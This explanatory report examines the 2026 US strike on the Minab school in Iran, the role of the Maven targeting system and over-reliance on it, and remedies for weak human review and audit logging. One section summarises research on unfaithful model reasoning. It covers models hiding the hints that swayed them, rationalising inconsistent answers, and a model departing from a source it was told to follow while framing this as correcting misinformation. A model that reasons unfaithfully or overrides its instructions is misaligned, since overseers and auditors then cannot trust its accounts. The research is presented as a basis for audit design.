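On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175, and at least 120 of the dead were children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR had confirmed that a preliminary internal Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

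Public satellite images show that the site had changed long before the strike. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Builders had finished the walls separating the school from the base by 2017, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings.

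Named officials have said little about how the school became a target. In March, Hegseth said only that the department was still investigating. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role, his office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

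Almost everything else comes from anonymous officials. Two dozen or more current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg, and other unnamed sources spoke to American newspapers. Their accounts largely agree on how the error arose:

1. The main targeting database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a separate tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the main database, so the note never reached commanders.
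3. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.
4. Before the war, officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism. The imagery that targeting staff used was seven years old.
5. The site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

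By this account, a school was mistaken for a naval base because of how people had classified the site years earlier, not because of an image model. The error entered Maven with the rest of the data. Similar errors happened before AI targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because none of the databases used to check the target showed the embassy there.

The officials told Bloomberg that AI did play a role in the failure to catch the mistake, because some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why the staff expected this is unclear. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. The aircraft experiments did not measure this kind of mistake, so the cadets' low error rate is weak evidence about whether similar officers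 would have avoided it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. It has reportedly since changed its software to re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Palantir's account of its contract and the officials' account of how staff behaved can both be true, since users often form their own idea of what a product does.

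Other accounts give AI a smaller part. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that, according to the New York Times, the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered system. Amnesty International USA reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "a human made that final call, not Claude". He was explaining why the strike did not breach his company's terms, whether or not Claude played a part.

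These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because relying too much on software is also a human error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Maven probably carried the wrong entry into the strike plan, and some staff may have trusted it to detect errors it was not meant to detect. Claude's involvement is unproven. No published official finding supports any of this, and nobody has shown that slower planning without AI would have corrected a database entry that had been wrong for years.

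Staff also missed chances, unrelated to software, to catch the mistake. Current targeting rules include target vetting, an optional step that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

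The department had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, although the rules did not require such a review. In a 10-hour day, one person would have 36 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would have 6 minutes. Neither could have examined every target properly in that time, but a team that started weeks earlier could at least have compared the sites near schools and hospitals with recent images.

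Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The mission, which did not have access to the Pentagon's findings, said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding.

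Officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* say the Pentagon's own report on the strike has been nearly complete for months, but the department says it is still investigating. The House committee's defence bill would require the department to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the department calls the report unfinished. The Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report. The cause of the strike was still officially unexplained on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

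### Remedies for poor review

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Researchers have tested several ways to make approval more meaningful. Most of the tests below involved civilians, and none took place in a wartime headquarters.

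**Training** has some experimental support. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Teaching the students about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems it didn't flag. This suggests that a course might help officers reject a bad recommendation but would probably do less to prevent a failure like the one officials described at Minab. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most, which is a reason to avoid very short courses.

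Training on the particular system could help correct mistaken expectations. If Central Command's staff had known that Maven did not check the age of the intelligence, they would have had less reason to assume it was current because the software gave no warning. Such training would require a one-page list of what the software does and does not check, updated with each version.

**A second reviewer** may not reduce these errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many of them as people working alone. One possible difficulty is lack of time: in the illustrative headquarters, the same 20 staff would have 6 minutes per review if each recommendation were reviewed twice. If each reviewer still caught half of the errors independently, only 25 of the 100 would pass. If the shorter time cut each reviewer's catch rate to 30 percent, 49 would pass, almost as many as the 50 that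 pass a single review. If either reviewer could reject a recommendation and each wrongly rejected 10 percent of the correct ones, the number of correct recommendations lost would rise from 90 to 171.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. At Minab, several reviews did not help because nobody had added the 2019 note to the targeting database. A second reviewer is more useful with a different source, such as a recent commercial satellite image, or a different job, such as looking only for reasons the target might be civilian.

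**Showing the evidence before the recommendation** makes reviewers form their own opinion first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar idea by having people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that made people think before they accepted the advice, for instance by asking for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did, but participants liked them less. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite also favours designs that encourage people to verify the output, and warns that over-simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

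Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's recommendation can also make them reject more correct recommendations. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. That may be acceptable for strikes, because a wrongly approved strike can kill civilians while a rejected one can often be reconsidered, but the method would be a poor choice for an air-defence crew facing incoming missiles.

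The aircraft experiments already used this safeguard, since every participant answered before seeing any advice. The participants' error rates may therefore be lower than those of analysts using a system like Maven, which puts a box around a possible target before the analyst has formed an opinion.

**Seeded errors** are mistakes that supervisors add to recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the use of such errors in training. People who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later output more carefully, although some still followed wrong advice.

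Seeding errors would also give a headquarters an estimate, which it otherwise lacks, of how many errors its reviewers miss. If supervisors seed 20 errors and reviewers catch 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If they seed 200 and reviewers catch 100, the range narrows to between 43 and 57 percent. The seeded errors must resemble real ones. An out-of-date database entry for a building that has become a clinic would be a good test, but an obviously absurd target would prove little. The software must also automatically remove every seeded target, including those that reviewers approve, before it can reach a weapon.

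A slower tempo gives reviewers more time, which experiments suggest can help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people who had longer to decide were better able to move away from an AI's wrong answer. But more time helps only if reviewers have information that could reveal an error. Reviewers could not have found the school in Minab by spending longer on a seven-year-old photograph.

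The risk of waiting depends on the target. Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack. Buildings on a pre-planned list do not move, so commanders could strike the well-verified ones first and delay striking the rest until someone has looked at a current image. They would lose some surprise, since an enemy under attack may empty its remaining bases. But if a mobile launcher is about to fire, waiting could let it kill people.

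Palantir's reported change to Maven offers a different remedy by having software look for the inconsistencies that people missed. It could compare thousands of entries with recent images, which no small team could do. But staff who hear that Maven now checks for outdated intelligence may check less themselves, and would then miss whatever the new feature misses. The department could test this by planting outdated entries and comparing how many its staff catch with the feature on and off.

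## What an audit needs

Some wrong recommendations will get through even careful review, and someone then has to find out how it happened. An auditor who arrives weeks later has to be able to answer six questions:

- What did the system know, and how old was that information?
- Which version of the software ran, and with what settings?
- What did it recommend?
- What did the reviewer see?
- What did the reviewer change, approve or reject?
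- Why?

An audit needs recorded data because witnesses can't be relied on to remember events correctly. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, members of its crew remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed that it had climbed steadily since take-off. Without the tapes, investigators would have had little reason to doubt the crew.

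### A record for one convoy

Suppose the ammunition planner recommends sending the next convoy to Battery A before Battery B, by the northern road. A captain approves the plan, and later that morning Battery B runs out of shells. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data, with times | Battery A: 180 rounds, reported at 04:50. Battery B: 240 rounds, reported at 21:15 the evening before. Southern bridge: damaged, from a photograph taken at 16:20 the day before |
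| Model and configuration | Optimiser version 3.2, with its danger penalty; language model version 8.1, with its settings |
| Instructions | The software's standing instructions in full, and the captain's request: "Keep both batteries firing until 18:00" |
| Retrieved documents | The 01:00 road bulletin and the brigade's supply order |
| Output, as displayed at 05:40 | "Battery A first, northern road. 85% chance of arrival by 09:30." Both stock figures, without their age |
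| Alternatives shown | Battery A first by the southern road; Battery B first by the northern road |
| Reviewer | The captain's name and post |
| Time spent | 4 minutes 30 seconds; opened the map but not the stock reports |
| Decision | Approved at 05:46 without changes |
| Reason | "A is supporting the morning attack. B has enough." |
| Outcome | The convoy reached Battery A at 09:20. Battery B ran out at 11:15 and could not fire when asked |

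The planner relied on a stock figure for Battery B that was more than eight hours old, and the screen did not show its age. The captain could have found the age by opening the stock report, but did not. None of the three plans on the screen split the load between the batteries. An auditor would still need Battery B's firing log to confirm that the figure was no longer correct by 05:40, but would know to ask for it.

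Now delete the source data and the alternatives shown.

| Question | Full record | Without the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Did the planner have a current stock figure for Battery B? | No, it was over eight hours old | Unknown |
| Could the captain have picked a plan from the list that supplied both batteries? | No | Unknown |
| Who approved the plan, and how quickly? | The captain, in 4 minutes 30 seconds | The same |
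| Did the plan work? | Only for Battery A | The same |

The shorter record names the captain and shows a quick approval and an artillery battery without shells. The two missing fields were both about the software, and without them the captain appears solely to blame.

The record has to contain copies of the data, because a link to the stock database would show the auditor today's figure instead of the one used at the time. The software should also log rejected recommendations so that an auditor can tell whether reviewers ever reject any. If an AI agent did the work, the record needs more than the final plan. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, recommends logging every step, including the model's input, each tool it used, what the tool returned and any retries.

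Auditors also need to know that nobody has edited the log. A common method is to store a short code, called a hash, with each entry. Software computes the hash from that entry and the hash before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so a copy of the latest hash kept at another headquarters would expose the change. This method can detect changes made after the software has written an entry, but not a false reason that the captain typed originally.

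### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Saving the inputs and running the system again usually works for an optimiser, which normally returns the same plan from the same data, version and settings. A language model is less predictable, so a rerun may not reproduce its original output.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software usually picks each one partly at random. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

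These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model on one setup assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers can then diverge.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company's engineers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers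 were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds to do what the normal software did in 26.

Most of these differences are harmless, as in the Feynman example, but some change the result. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller test that ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and the output changed in one of them. This shows that the problem can still occur with late-2025 software, but not how often.

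For a headquarters, changes to the data and the model are probably a bigger problem than arithmetic. By the time an auditor reruns the convoy request, the stock database and road bulletin have changed, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model version. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random choices cannot prevent any of these changes. An auditor needs a saved copy of everything the model received and a contract that keeps the old version available.

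The software has to save the original output because reruns can't establish what the captain read at 05:40. Reruns can still help show whether the recommendation was a fluke.

### Why the model's reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who treats this text as the explanation for a recommendation may be misled, because the model may have reached its answer in another way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

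In a common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

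*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7 percent of the time, and the best did so 89.9 percent of the time. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the rate across all models was only 53.9 percent. That is a concern for a headquarters, because an officer who writes "I assume A goes first?" may get agreement supported by reasons that never mention the remark.

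In a rougher count based on keywords, Young also found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A log that keeps only the final answer would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements. All of these rates are approximate, since three methods of grading the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

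*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, since any short explanation leaves something out. But an auditor who wants to know whether the captain's wording influenced the plan needs the detail that the model omitted.

Without planted hints, unfaithful reasoning seems much rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models and one baseline model on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that consistently answers "no" to both must be adjusting its arguments to fit its answer. Asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres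 and answered no. Asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, and in one reply it argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents.

In a test that asks each comparison question in both directions, GPT-4o-mini's reasoning led to contradictory answers in 13.49 percent of pairs, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in 0.04 percent. The low figure is encouraging, but the test can't detect flawed reasoning when the answers are consistent. An auditor could test an AI convoy planner the same way by asking whether the northern road is safer than the southern one, and then whether the southern road is safer than the northern one.

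Reasoning can also mislead when it openly states what the model did. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to stay faithful to a source document. On one class of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1 percent of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed without mentioning it. The Claude texts look responsible to anyone who has not seen the original instruction. If an officer asks for an exact summary of an enemy broadcast full of lies, a "corrected" summary is a failure, and an auditor could recognize it only from the instructions field.

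Faithful reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link across models and question sets between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help in the most relevant recent test, though they might eventually. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three such tools than by reading the conversation alone. However, the two main models tested were fairly small, and the same kinds of tool have helped to find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

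The method Karvonen and colleagues used to check the predictions is more promising for auditors. They edited the prompt and ran the model 30 times on each version. In one case, a model misread some code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two labels in the code. A full investigation, with several such edits, cost roughly $1 to $2. An auditor could change Battery B's stock figure in the saved convoy request, or delete the captain's remark, and see whether the recommendation changes. This gives better evidence of what influences the model than the model's own account does, but it requires the exact inputs and the same model version.

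### What the rules require

The wording of the US Department of Defense's principle that AI should be "traceable" mainly concerns the methods, data sources and design documents behind a system. The department could document the convoy planner's design thoroughly and still keep no record of what the planner recommended on a given morning.

The Defense Department's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software development, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), is more specific. Under it, each project's evidence package includes a record of models, versions and significant datasets alongside the list of software components. An auditor could use that record to find which model wrote a faulty line of the planner's code, but not which model put Battery A first.

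The department's instruction also requires officials to set performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability" and monitor them continuously while the system is in use. Monitoring should reveal a general decline in the planner's accuracy, but the requirement does not oblige anyone to save individual recommendations. AI tools for writing the department's own software must allow designated authorities to audit their use, but the instruction has no equivalent clause for tools that write plans.

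Federal law separately requires agencies to keep records that adequately document their decisions. This probably covers the captain's approval, but the law predates language models and does not mention prompts, versions or rejected alternatives. The Senate committee's defence bill would go further by requiring a record of target selection for the systems it covers.

British and NATO rules do not appear to be stricter on this point. NATO's principle of explainability and traceability leaves the details to its members, and the published part of Britain's JSP 936 does not seem to list what a headquarters must log for each recommendation. A unit in any of these forces could follow the published rules and still fail to log several of the fields in the convoy record.

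### Obstacles to a complete record

Classification limits who can read a record. The log of a strike may contain satellite images, intercepted messages and an ally's reports, each with its own restrictions. The whole record is as restricted as its most sensitive part. Software could keep the times, versions, reviewer and decision in a separate layer with fewer restrictions. More auditors could then check whether a review took place, even if only a few could judge the evidence.

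Supplier secrecy leaves a different gap in the audit record that logging at the headquarters cannot fill. Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for cases where the armed forces know a model only through its supplier's documents and so cannot reconstruct why it changed or refused something. Some suppliers also give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Audit records are easy to store until they include images. Suppose each record has 200 kilobytes of text and a headquarters makes 1,000 records a day. The daily total is 200 megabytes, which a field link of one megabit per second could send in about 27 minutes. Adding 100 megabytes of images to each record raises the daily total to about 100 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send. Because many recommendations rely on the same photographs, the software can store each image once. It can also send the text first.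 It should encrypt everything, because an enemy who captured the log could learn how the headquarters makes decisions.

Fear of blame may be the hardest obstacle. An entry in the time-spent field could end a captain's career, and officers who know this may leave the screen open for ten minutes, type "concur" as the reason, or settle the matter by telephone. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, interprets the new instruction as suggesting that personnel could be held liable if AI-generated code goes wrong, and planners may well expect the same.

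The American armed forces already have a partial model for such audits in aviation. After a serious crash, they can run a safety investigation separately from the legal one and promise witnesses that commanders won't use their statements to punish them. Headquarters could investigate ordinary planning errors the same way and keep disciplinary investigation for suspected crimes and falsified records.

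### Who can audit

The unit's own commander will usually investigate first, and has the best access but the least independence. The Defense Department's Inspector General is more independent and can demand documents from officials and contractors. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an Inspector General's investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if stopping it is necessary for national security. Congress must be told when that happens.

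Congress can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold money, and it can send GAO to examine a programme. Its main weakness is delay, as in the long wait for the Pentagon's report on Minab. In Britain, a public inquiry set up under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses and documents, but a minister has to decide to hold one.

American courts rarely examine military strikes. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and its owners sued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit in 2010 because it considered the decision to attack a matter for the political branches. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. A court-martial can try an individual soldier, but only if the military decides to bring charges.

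### Responsibility when the record is incomplete

Fields missing from an audit record affect each kind of responsibility differently. Under international law, a state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces even if no one can identify the officer or software component at fault. An international court may also draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence when one state controls the proof. The International Court of Justice did this in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters.

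Criminal guilt is personal, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If nobody can establish what a commander saw, a conviction is unlikely, even if the commander was reckless. A gap in the record can also hurt an innocent commander, because a saved copy of the screen may be the best evidence that it was reasonable to rely on the information available at the time.

In American civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party destroyed them on purpose. Careless logging therefore carries a smaller penalty than deliberate deletion, so organisations have little reason to log more than they must.

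Within the armed forces, a commander can lose a post without any such proof, and the person whose name is on the approval is the easiest to blame. In the convoy example that is the captain, although others decided not to display the age of the stock figures or log the alternatives. A fairer rule would make a named official responsible for the completeness of each system's log before the system is used. If the log then failed, the investigation would begin with that official's decisions as well as the captain's.
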